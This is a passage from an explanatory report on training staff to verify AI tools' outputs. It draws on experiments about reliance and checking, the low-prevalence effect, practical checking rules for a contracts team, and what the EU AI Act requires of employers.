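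The gap exists partly because researchers seldom measure checking. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews experiments with conversational AI and separates scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking) from verification and reliance. All 18 studies in its main table examined reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. Some of the six used loose measures, such as whether people copied or edited the AI's text. Only one, by Cabrera and colleagues, described how accurate the AI was on particular kinds of case, and it measured how many errors people detected, not whether they looked anything up.

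Making people more sceptical of AI may achieve little by itself. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment in which countermeasures made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. In another experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how much medical students followed its diagnostic advice.

### Fewer look-ups when the AI is confident

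In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) gave people more useful information than an average error rate. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true, and saw an AI's estimate of the probability that each one was. The researchers had adjusted the estimates so that about 90% of the statements rated 90% likely to be true were true. People could therefore tell from each estimate how likely they were to be wrong if they followed the AI on that statement. The instructions explained this, and comprehension questions tested whether people understood it.

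In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, and in September another 2,000 judged 40 each. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access. Every screen had a link to a Google search, and the researchers recorded clicks, time spent and whether people said they had used any outside source. In July, people reported using an outside source for 63.7% of statements and clicked the link for 36.0%. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI rated it as certainly true than when it rated the chance at 50%.

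In September, people saw the AI's estimate for some of the statements they judged. For the others, they knew only that about 65% of all the statements were true. The table shows how seeing the estimate changed their behaviour.

| AI's estimate that the statement was true | Used an outside source | Clicked the search link | Time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 25% | −7.4 points | −3.9 points | −4.4 seconds |
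| 25% to 75% | −2.9 points | −1.9 points | −1.0 second |
| Above 75% | −10.6 points | −8.0 points | −7.0 seconds |

People mostly cut back on checking where a check was worth least, as the checking rule recommends. They earned 35 cents and a chance of a larger prize for each correct answer. Counting only the 35 cents, a perfect check of a statement rated 95% likely to be true would earn an average of 1.75 cents more than following the AI, compared with 17.5 cents more for a statement rated 50%. But people also looked up the uncertain statements slightly less often than they did without the AI, rather than using the saved effort to check them more.

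Less checking did little harm in this study. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that it made people's own information about 0.1 percentage points less accurate overall, and 2.7 points less accurate on statements the AI rated as probably false.

### Checking, and then overrating the result

People lost more accuracy through how they used what they found. When the AI's estimate was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed it. Their own judgment helped on uncertain statements. At an estimate of 50%, where following the AI amounts to tossing a coin, they got 62% right. Over all statements in July, these gains and losses nearly cancelled out. People got 73.5% right, compared with 73.3% if they had always followed the AI.

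People might have undervalued the AI or overvalued their own information. To find out which, Agarwal and colleagues estimated how far people's answers shifted in response to each source, and compared those shifts with an ideal decision-maker's. Correcting people's overconfidence in their own information would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight they gave the AI would have raised it by only 0.1. People's answers were overconfident, since 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. They remained overconfident even though the screen showed the right answer after every statement.

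The estimates rest on strong assumptions, including that everyone combines the two kinds of information in the same way, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. An earlier study, also led by Agarwal, found the reverse in radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight but were not overconfident. Perhaps professionals know their own abilities better than online workers do but are warier of outside advice. If so, a contracts officer may behave more like the radiologists.

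More teaching about the AI's error rate would probably have done little for people like these online workers, because they already gave its estimates roughly the right weight. They needed to know how often their own checks led them to the wrong answer. An employer could measure this by scoring staff's checks against known answers.

### Less effort with a better tool

Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied the stated error rate. He hired 181 professional recruiters for an hour each to decide which of 44 job applicants to interview, judging only their mathematical ability. The applications used data from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so every decision had a right answer. Recruiters could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

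Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI whose recommendations were right 100%, about 85%, or about 75% of the time, and their instructions stated which. They tried the AI on eight applications with feedback, then received no feedback on the 32 decisions that counted. Each section of an application stayed hidden until the recruiter clicked on it, so the computer recorded how much evidence each person looked at.

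Recruiters with the 75%-accurate AI spent more time and effort on the applications than those with the 85%-accurate AI, were less likely to follow the recommendation automatically, and made more accurate decisions. Agarwal and colleagues, citing this experiment, report that recruiters put in nearly 40% less effort with the more accurate AI. Most of these effects came from the more experienced recruiters, probably because they were better able to improve on the AI's advice when they tried.

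The recruiters' effort therefore varied with the error rate, but it is less clear how much of this came from being told the rate, because the AI's real accuracy differed too. But during the eight practice applications, a recruiter would have seen an average of 1.2 errors from the better AI and 2 from the worse one, which is hardly enough to tell them apart. So the stated rate probably had some influence, unless the recruiters noticed implausible recommendations later.

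Dell'Acqua explains the result with a model in which a worker can always find the right answer through hard work, but does that work only when the AI leaves enough doubt. A better AI leaves less doubt, so the worker accepts its answer more often, and the worker's decisions with the AI can become less accurate.

The contracts team could face the same problem even if everyone acted sensibly. Suppose an update reduces the tool's error rate from 12% to 8%. If a five-minute check catches 80% of errors and a missed error wastes an hour, checking saves time only when the error rate is above 10.4%, so the team should check every summary before the update and none after it. Missed errors then rise from 2.4 to 8 per hundred summaries, although the total time spent on checks and missed errors falls from 644 minutes to 480. If the employer finds 8 missed errors unacceptable, an hour was too low an estimate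 of the harm each one does.

### Habitual checkers

People who use a chatbot without knowing its error rate seem to check its answers largely out of habit. The 199 participants in *The Decision to Verify* didn't know that the chatbot was wrong on three of the six questions. They were no more likely to open a non-AI source when it was wrong than when it was right. Differences between people accounted for about nine-tenths of the variation in checking that the measured factors didn't explain.

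People who trusted chatbots more opened such sources less often. One wrote, "I use chatgpt through my day, so I kind of blindly trust it." Familiarity with AI terms and concepts did not reliably predict checking, although people with more of it did better when the chatbot was wrong. The researchers measured trust and familiarity after the task, so the task itself may have influenced the answers. Most people abandoned the study when asked to install a browser extension that recorded the pages they opened, so those who stayed may be unusual.

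People were more likely to open outside sources for questions they thought were hard for a chatbot, which is a more encouraging result for teaching staff where a tool tends to fail. But they rated difficulty after answering, so finding pages that disagreed may have made a question seem hard. Their ratings were also unreliable, and people who rated a question as hard were more likely to reject the chatbot's answer when it was correct.

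Opening more non-AI pages did not predict more correct answers. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions on which online sources are confusing. One question was which non-primates first showed that they recognised themselves in a mirror. The answer was bottlenose dolphins, but many sources name Asian elephants because a later study of them became better known. Blanchard and colleagues therefore distinguish attempted from successful verification. The contracts team has an advantage because the agreement itself determines the renewal date.

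### Why knowledge may not become checking

A check can take as long as the work it is meant to protect. If a contracts officer had to spend an hour reading the whole agreement to verify each summary, checking her five daily summaries would take five hours. At an error rate of 5%, an hour-long reading that caught 95% of errors would be worthwhile only if a missed error wasted more than 21 hours. A course can teach a shorter check, such as comparing only the dates, parties and liability caps with the relevant clauses. Shortening the check further depends on the tool, which could give a clause number for each statement in the summary.

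Blanchard and colleagues report that people rely less on wrong answers when the answers come with sources. Explanations may only make an answer feel complete, and they can increase reliance on right and wrong answers alike. Sources make checking easier, but only if people use them. In *The Decision to Verify*, links the chatbot supplied made up just 1% of the pages people opened outside AI tools.

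Deadlines and targets limit how many checks staff can do. Dell'Acqua's recruiters had about 82 seconds for each application. Suppose a contracts officer has five summaries a day, and her daily target leaves time for two five-minute checks. Training can't give her time for a third check, but it can help her choose which two summaries to check. If one agreement in ten has amendments, two checks will cover all the amended agreements on about 99% of days. If missed errors are expensive enough that she should check all five summaries, her manager has to lower the target.

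Sometimes no independent source is available. The tool may have summarised a phone call that nobody recorded, or an agreement stored in a system the officer can't open. She may then ask the tool again. In *The Decision to Verify*, people with more trust in chatbots were more likely to send messages to the study's chatbot. A trainer can explain that asking again doesn't verify the answer, but the employer has to keep a recording, provide access or stop using the tool for that work.

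The person who decides whether to check may also bear little of the loss from an error. If *q* is the share of the loss that falls on her, a check is worth her while when

p × s × q × L > c

In the earlier example with a 5% error rate and ten hours at stake, a check saves an average of 24 minutes across everyone affected. If only a tenth of the loss falls on her, the check saves her an average of 2.4 minutes but takes her 5. She has reason to check only if she bears at least 21% of the loss.

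Accurate training can make this problem worse. Suppose she had believed the tool was wrong 20% of the time. A check would have seemed to save her 9.6 minutes, so she would have checked everything. The firm needs her to do that, because it loses ten hours to each missed error. Once she learns the true rate is 5%, she has reason to stop. The employer could keep her checking by exaggerating the error rate, but she would probably find out, and might reject good summaries until she did. The employer would do better to give her credit for time spent checking, and to trace missed errors back to the person who accepted the summary.

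We have little evidence on how well such incentives work. Small payments for correct answers made no detectable difference in the speed-dating experiments, but participants couldn't look anything up. Agarwal and colleagues leave the question of how to design information and incentives together to future research.

### Rare errors are easy to miss

Staff who do check may overlook an error because errors are rare. Psychologists call this the *low-prevalence effect*. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for a target in cluttered pictures. Participants missed 7% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did.

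The effect also occurs among experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer remained rare. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When six radiologists later read the same cases in a session where half the mammograms showed cancer, they missed 12%.

This complicates the checking rule, because the catch rate may fall along with the error rate. Suppose a tool has an error rate of 1% and a missed error wastes ten hours. A five-minute check that catches 93% of errors saves 5.6 minutes on average, so it is just worthwhile. If rarer errors lower the catch rate to 70%, the check saves only 4.2 minutes and is no longer worthwhile. These catch rates come from the picture searches, and nobody knows whether people comparing a summary with an agreement would show the same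 drop.

In a 2007 follow-up, *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues traced the effect to a higher criterion, meaning that people needed more evidence to report a target when targets were rare, rather than to a reduced ability to tell targets from other objects. Several attempts to correct this failed. Interrupting the search with short bursts of practice, in which targets were common and people got full feedback, helped them keep a better criterion when targets were rare and they got no feedback.

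Part of the laboratory effect may come from haste. Fleck and Mitroff found in 2007 that people missed far fewer rare targets when they could correct their previous response, which suggests that they had often pressed the wrong key out of habit. Such slips are less likely to explain missed cancers.

For an employer, these results favour short, repeated practice sessions with many seeded errors and immediate feedback over a single course. Seeding errors into live work would also make them less rare. Both would probably increase false alarms, because people would need less evidence before flagging an error, and neither would help staff who never open the agreement.

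### Taking some checks away

An employer can also have people check only some of the AI's outputs. In September, Agarwal and colleagues tested a system that accepted the AI's verdict whenever its estimate was below 33% or above 69%, and gave people only the remaining statements. The combined accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 72.3% when people saw the AI's estimates but judged every statement themselves. The average time per statement, counting automated ones as zero seconds, fell from 44.6 to 20.0 seconds. Accuracy was almost the same, at 74.7%, in a similar version that hid the AI's estimates of individual statements from people.

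The contracts team could do something similar by accepting summaries of ordinary agreements unchecked and giving every amended agreement to a person. It would need reliable error rates for each kind of agreement. The tool's own confidence might not be a good enough guide, as Ahuja found with summaries of company filings. The team would also have to make exceptions for valuable agreements, because some contract mistakes matter more than others, whereas the fact-checking experiment counted every mistake equally.

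People may have less to add as the tools improve. In a revision dated August 2026, Agarwal and colleagues estimate what would happen if GPT-5.6 Sol replaced GPT-4o. The best system would still give people some statements, but far fewer than with GPT-4o, and would be only negligibly more accurate than the AI alone. They ran no new experiment with people, and assumed that people would respond to the newer model's estimates as they did to GPT-4o's in 2024.

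## How should an employer run such training, and what does the law ask?

An employer should measure the tool's error rates on its own work, let staff practise on the tool's real mistakes, and agree in advance which outputs somebody must check. Experiments support some of these steps, while others rest on analogy or judgement. EU law requires employers only to support their staff's AI literacy, not to show that staff check the tool's work better as a result.

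### What employers do now

TechRadar's *'This is a training and trust problem, not an AI problem'* describes a survey of 2,000 UK workers. 16% had received AI training related to their role, and 35% had received no AI training or guidance. 24% said they verified an AI tool's answers before going ahead, and 39% had acted on an answer that turned out to be inaccurate or unsuitable.

The polling firm Censuswide ran the survey for O'Reilly, which sells training and so had an interest in finding a shortage of it. Respondents described their own habits and may have exaggerated how often they check. The 39% is probably too low, because people who never check may not find out that an answer was wrong. TechRadar doesn't report whether trained workers checked more than untrained ones, which an employer would want to know before buying a course.

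Even when a course exists, staff may not take it. *Facial Recognition Services* (2023), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, examined seven federal law enforcement agencies that used outside services to search for faces in criminal investigations. Usable records from six of them showed about 63,000 searches between October 2019 and March 2022. The agencies ran about 60,000 of those without requiring any training in facial recognition.

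Only 10 of the 196 FBI staff who had used one service, Clearview AI, had completed training. The FBI's 24-hour course covered how to interpret the results and how changes such as ageing could affect them, but the FBI recommended it only to some staff and did not require it. Officials had nevertheless told the bureau's AI Ethics Council that the course was compulsory for one unit, and GAO found that the council approved the unit's use of the service partly for that reason.

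Making a course compulsory helps, but someone still has to enforce it. Homeland Security Investigations required two courses lasting about four and a half hours altogether, but 15 of its 106 Clearview users ran searches before finishing them, and they accounted for 21% of the searches. Officials said they had not known about this. The Marshals Service cut its active accounts from 103 to three, trained all three users, and had everyone else send photographs to them. That approach would suit a tool that few people need, but not one that a whole team uses every day.

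GAO has since marked all its training recommendations as implemented, though three on privacy were still open at their latest updates. The FBI made training compulsory in December 2023, and Homeland Security Investigations now gives accounts only to trained staff. These records show who took a course, but not whether trained staff make fewer mistakes.

### Measure the tool and write a one-page sheet

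The contracts team could start by scoring the tool's summaries of 100 amended agreements and 100 others. The team should use the 15-minute reading, which catches 95% of errors, because the five-minute comparison catches only 80% and would make the tool look better than it is. Scoring all 200 would take 50 hours, or a little over six for each of the team's eight members.

Suppose they find 25 errors among the amended agreements and three among the others. The confidence interval for the amended agreements is then entirely above 10.4%, the break-even rate for an error that wastes an hour. The interval for the others is entirely below it, with an upper end of about 9%. So 200 summaries are enough to decide what to check, even though neither rate is precise.

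Whether the scoring is worth 50 hours depends on how much the team was checking before. A team that had been checking nothing would save a net 28 minutes a day by checking the four amended agreements it gets each day, and would recover the 50 hours in about 107 working days. If the vendor replaced the model before then, the team would have lost time. A team that had been checking everything would save 132 minutes a day and recover the 50 hours in 23 days.

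The results should fit on one page. This sheet includes the figures for the tool that looks for unlimited indemnity clauses, assuming a check takes five minutes and catches 80% of errors.

| Output | How often it is wrong | Check it if a mistake would waste more than |
|---|---|---|
| Summary of an amended agreement | 25 in 100 | 25 minutes |
| Summary of another agreement of a kind in the sample | 3 in 100 | 3½ hours |
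| Alarm for an unlimited indemnity | 50 in 59 | 7 minutes |
| No alarm for an unlimited indemnity | 1 in 940 | nearly 100 hours |
| Summary of a kind of agreement not in the sample | Not known | Always check |

The last row is there because people who learn where a tool does well tend to overgeneralize, as they did in the study by Stringham and colleagues. The sheet should also give the date, the model and the team's definition of an error, so staff can tell when it is out of date.

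The case for local measurement rests mostly on arithmetic and judgement. Experiments suggest that people understand counts better than percentages, but there is no experimental evidence that a sheet like this one changes how much staff check the tool's work.

### Practise on real mistakes

The scoring also provides 28 real errors to practise on. In a two-hour session, each member could work through 24 agreements, six of which have wrong summaries. She looks at each agreement and predicts whether the tool summarised it correctly. She then reads the summary, decides whether to accept it, and immediately learns whether it was right. The trainer should include both wrong statements and omissions, and explain that the session contains far more errors than ordinary work. It makes sense to keep about half of the errors for a later test.

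This step has the best experimental support. In both the Berlin simulations and the chatbot experiments, people relied less on a system after feedback on its failures. However, none of those experiments involved staff checking documents at work, and asking people to predict errors before seeing the output is an addition based on judgement. In the Marshals Service's training, the vendor similarly runs example searches and goes through the results with staff, but GAO gives no evidence of the effect.

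### Agree what somebody must always check

Staff who have learned the error rates shouldn't have to decide each time whether to check. The team could agree to check every summary of an amended agreement against its source, along with every summary where a mistake would be very expensive. Checking four amended agreements a day takes about 20 minutes, and the manager has to allow time for it. Ideally, the software would also withhold those summaries until somebody has opened the agreement.

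Two American missile defence systems show how training can reinforce a rule like this or undermine it. The Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS both track aircraft and missiles and can fire at them with or without a human decision. Kahn and colleagues argue that the two services taught their operators to treat very similar machines differently.

Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, and critics said Patriot training emphasised "rote drills" over judgement. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units were involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them, the system misclassified coalition aircraft, and a total of three people were killed. In some of the incidents, the system was in a mode that needed a person's approval, and an operator approved the wrong target. One researcher wrote that a semi-automatic system with poorly trained staff is "de facto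 a fully automated system".

The Navy put more weight on human decisions. Several qualified sailors work to identify each aircraft, even when AEGIS can do it automatically, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might not be working properly. But in 1988 the crew of the AEGIS ship USS *Vincennes*, under extreme stress, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed nearly 300 people. The crew had reported a military aircraft descending, although AEGIS correctly showed a civilian aircraft climbing.

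These cases can't show which approach is safer, because Kahn and colleagues don't compare how often each system was used or how often it was right. The 1991 manual appeared after the *Vincennes* disaster, so it isn't evidence of what that crew had learned. But the Patriot incidents illustrate a risk for the contracts team. If the team's software has a button that approves all forty summaries at once, and its targets reward people for pressing it, a lesson about amended agreements will probably have little effect.

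The evidence for fixed rules is somewhat better in office-like work, where Agarwal and colleagues improved accuracy by giving people only some of the statements to judge. However, their system chose which statements to give people based on the AI's confidence, while the team would choose by type of agreement.

### Plant errors in live work

Staff may follow the checking rule and still miss errors, and the employer won't know, because nobody has a list of the real errors that got through. If the employer plants some errors, it can count how many of them staff catch. That gives an estimate of *s*, the catch rate in the rule, which the employer would otherwise have to guess.

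Airports do this with a system called threat image projection. While a security officer screens passengers' bags, the software occasionally adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to a bag's X-ray image. The officer soon finds out whether she caught or missed it, and the airport gets a record of how well its staff are doing. Real weapons are so rare that an officer would otherwise get almost no feedback on whether she can spot one. The planted images also make targets more common, which should help because people tend to miss rare ones.

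An airport runs little risk when an officer misses a planted image, because the weapon it shows isn't in the bag. But the contracts team's summaries go to clients, so a planted error that nobody catches can do as much damage as a real one, and it would be harder to explain because the firm put it there on purpose.

The safest arrangement is to plant the error in a copy. A colleague checks a summary, saves the correct version, and changes a date or removes a clause in the copy that the reviewer will see. Whether the reviewer accepts or rejects the copy, the software shows her the error and restores the correct version before anyone can send the altered one. If the software can't do this reliably, the team should use planted errors only in practice sessions.

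The employer should plant errors only in summaries that staff are supposed to check. If the rule allows staff to accept an ordinary renewal unchecked, an error planted there would catch out people who had followed the rule. The contracts team handles about 20 amended agreements a week, so it could plant one error a week among them, or 13 in three months. If staff caught ten of the 13, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate would run from about 46% to 95%. A sample of that size could reveal very poor checking but not a modest improvement.

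Staff may also feel that their employer is trying to trick them. Announcing the scheme before it starts, explaining roughly how often planted errors will appear, and publishing results only for the whole team would help. In some countries, the employer may also have to consult staff representatives. The employer shouldn't use the results in appraisals, partly because each person would meet only one or two planted errors in three months, too few to judge anyone fairly. Knowing about the scheme may make people check more carefully, which the employer would presumably welcome.

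The planted errors need to resemble the tool's own. If a colleague invents them, staff may learn to spot the colleague's mistakes rather than the tool's. Copying the types of error found during scoring should reduce this risk.

The evidence for this step comes from airports and from the laboratory searches for rare targets, so applying it to documents relies on analogy. The safeguards are matters of judgement.

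### Test again after three months and after each model change

The team should test itself again after about three months, using the errors it held back from the first session. Lessons can fade, as they did in the trial by Steib and colleagues. Three months is only a convenient interval, and nobody has established how quickly people lose the habit of checking a tool.

A new model is a reason to test both the tool and the staff earlier than planned. Kahn and colleagues describe how drivers get new driver-assistance features through software updates, with written notes but no exam. In December 2023, Tesla recalled two million vehicles and sent them an update meant to keep drivers attentive. The update included more prominent alerts but no training, and drivers could skip the written summary. Kahn and colleagues recommend that organisations consider making users qualify again where the technology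 warrants it. Staff who know the old model's weaknesses may similarly trust the new one on tasks where it is unreliable, though cars are only an analogy for office tools.

Scoring the new model should take less time than scoring the old one, because the team has already recorded the correct dates, parties and clauses for the 200 agreements. It can run the same agreements through the new model and compare the summaries with that record. If that takes five minutes per summary, scoring takes about 17 hours instead of 50. The team should add some recent agreements in case the mix of work has changed, and stop using practice examples that show mistakes the new model no longer makes.

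### What the EU AI Act asks

Under the EU's AI Act, a *provider* develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A *deployer* uses an AI system in its work, so an employer that buys a tool is normally a deployer. Four articles of the Act are relevant to training.

| Article | What it asks for | Whose duty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Measures to support staff's AI literacy | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Since 2 February 2025; present wording since 27 July 2026 |
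| 13 | Instructions that include the system's accuracy | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 14 | A system that enables its overseers to understand its limits and stay aware of automation bias | Providers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| 26 | Overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support | Deployers of high-risk systems | From 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |

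The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, set the later dates. The 2027 date applies to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as sorting job applications, and the 2028 date applies to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. High-risk systems on the market before those dates are generally exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

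A tool that summarises commercial contracts is probably not high-risk, so only Article 4 would apply to the contracts team. If the firm also used AI to rank job applicants, as in Dell'Acqua's experiment, it would have to meet the stricter requirements for that system.

The Omnibus weakened Article 4. The original text, copied in Springlex's *Article 4 AI literacy*, required employers to take measures to "ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy. They now have to take measures "to support the development" of it, and the article explicitly doesn't require them to guarantee any particular level for any individual. The European Union gave the burden on smaller businesses as one reason for the change. Employers still have a duty, which A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's briefing, calls an "obligation of means". This makes them responsible for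 trying but not for the result.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act requires employers to take account of what staff already know and the context in which they will use the system. Training based on the tool's errors on the team's own agreements would fit that requirement well. But the article doesn't mention error rates, so a general AI literacy course may also satisfy it.

Article 13 comes closest to requiring anyone to disclose an error rate. The provider's instructions must state the accuracy that it has tested and that users can expect, along with any known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. In principle, this could give employers an average error rate and some failure patterns. But the figures come from the provider's tests, not the employer's work, and the article doesn't require the employer to teach them to staff.

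Article 14 names automation bias. According to the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the provider must supply the system in a way that lets overseers "remain aware of the possible tendency" to over-rely on it. Skitka's experiment with the flight monitor suggests that awareness may not be enough.

The legal paper *Automation bias in the AI Act* also argues that the focus on providers doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. A provider can add an on-screen warning but can't lower a daily target that leaves no time to check. The paper adds that a duty to enable awareness is hard to enforce.

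Article 26 applies directly to an employer that deploys a high-risk AI system. It requires the system's overseers to have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", as quoted in Springlex's *Article 26 Obligations of deployers of high-risk AI systems*. An overseer who has taken a course but has no time to open the source document arguably lacks that support. The employer must also take measures to ensure that staff use the system according to its instructions, so if those instructions call for a particular check, carrying it out becomes part of the employer's legal duty.

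None of the four articles explicitly requires evidence that training changes what people do. Article 26 comes closest, because a regulator could argue that people who regularly accept wrong outputs are not competent to oversee the system. But the article sets no test of competence and no minimum share of errors an overseer must catch. An employer could therefore keep a complete register of finished courses, as the audited agencies should have done, and still not know whether anyone opens the agreement.
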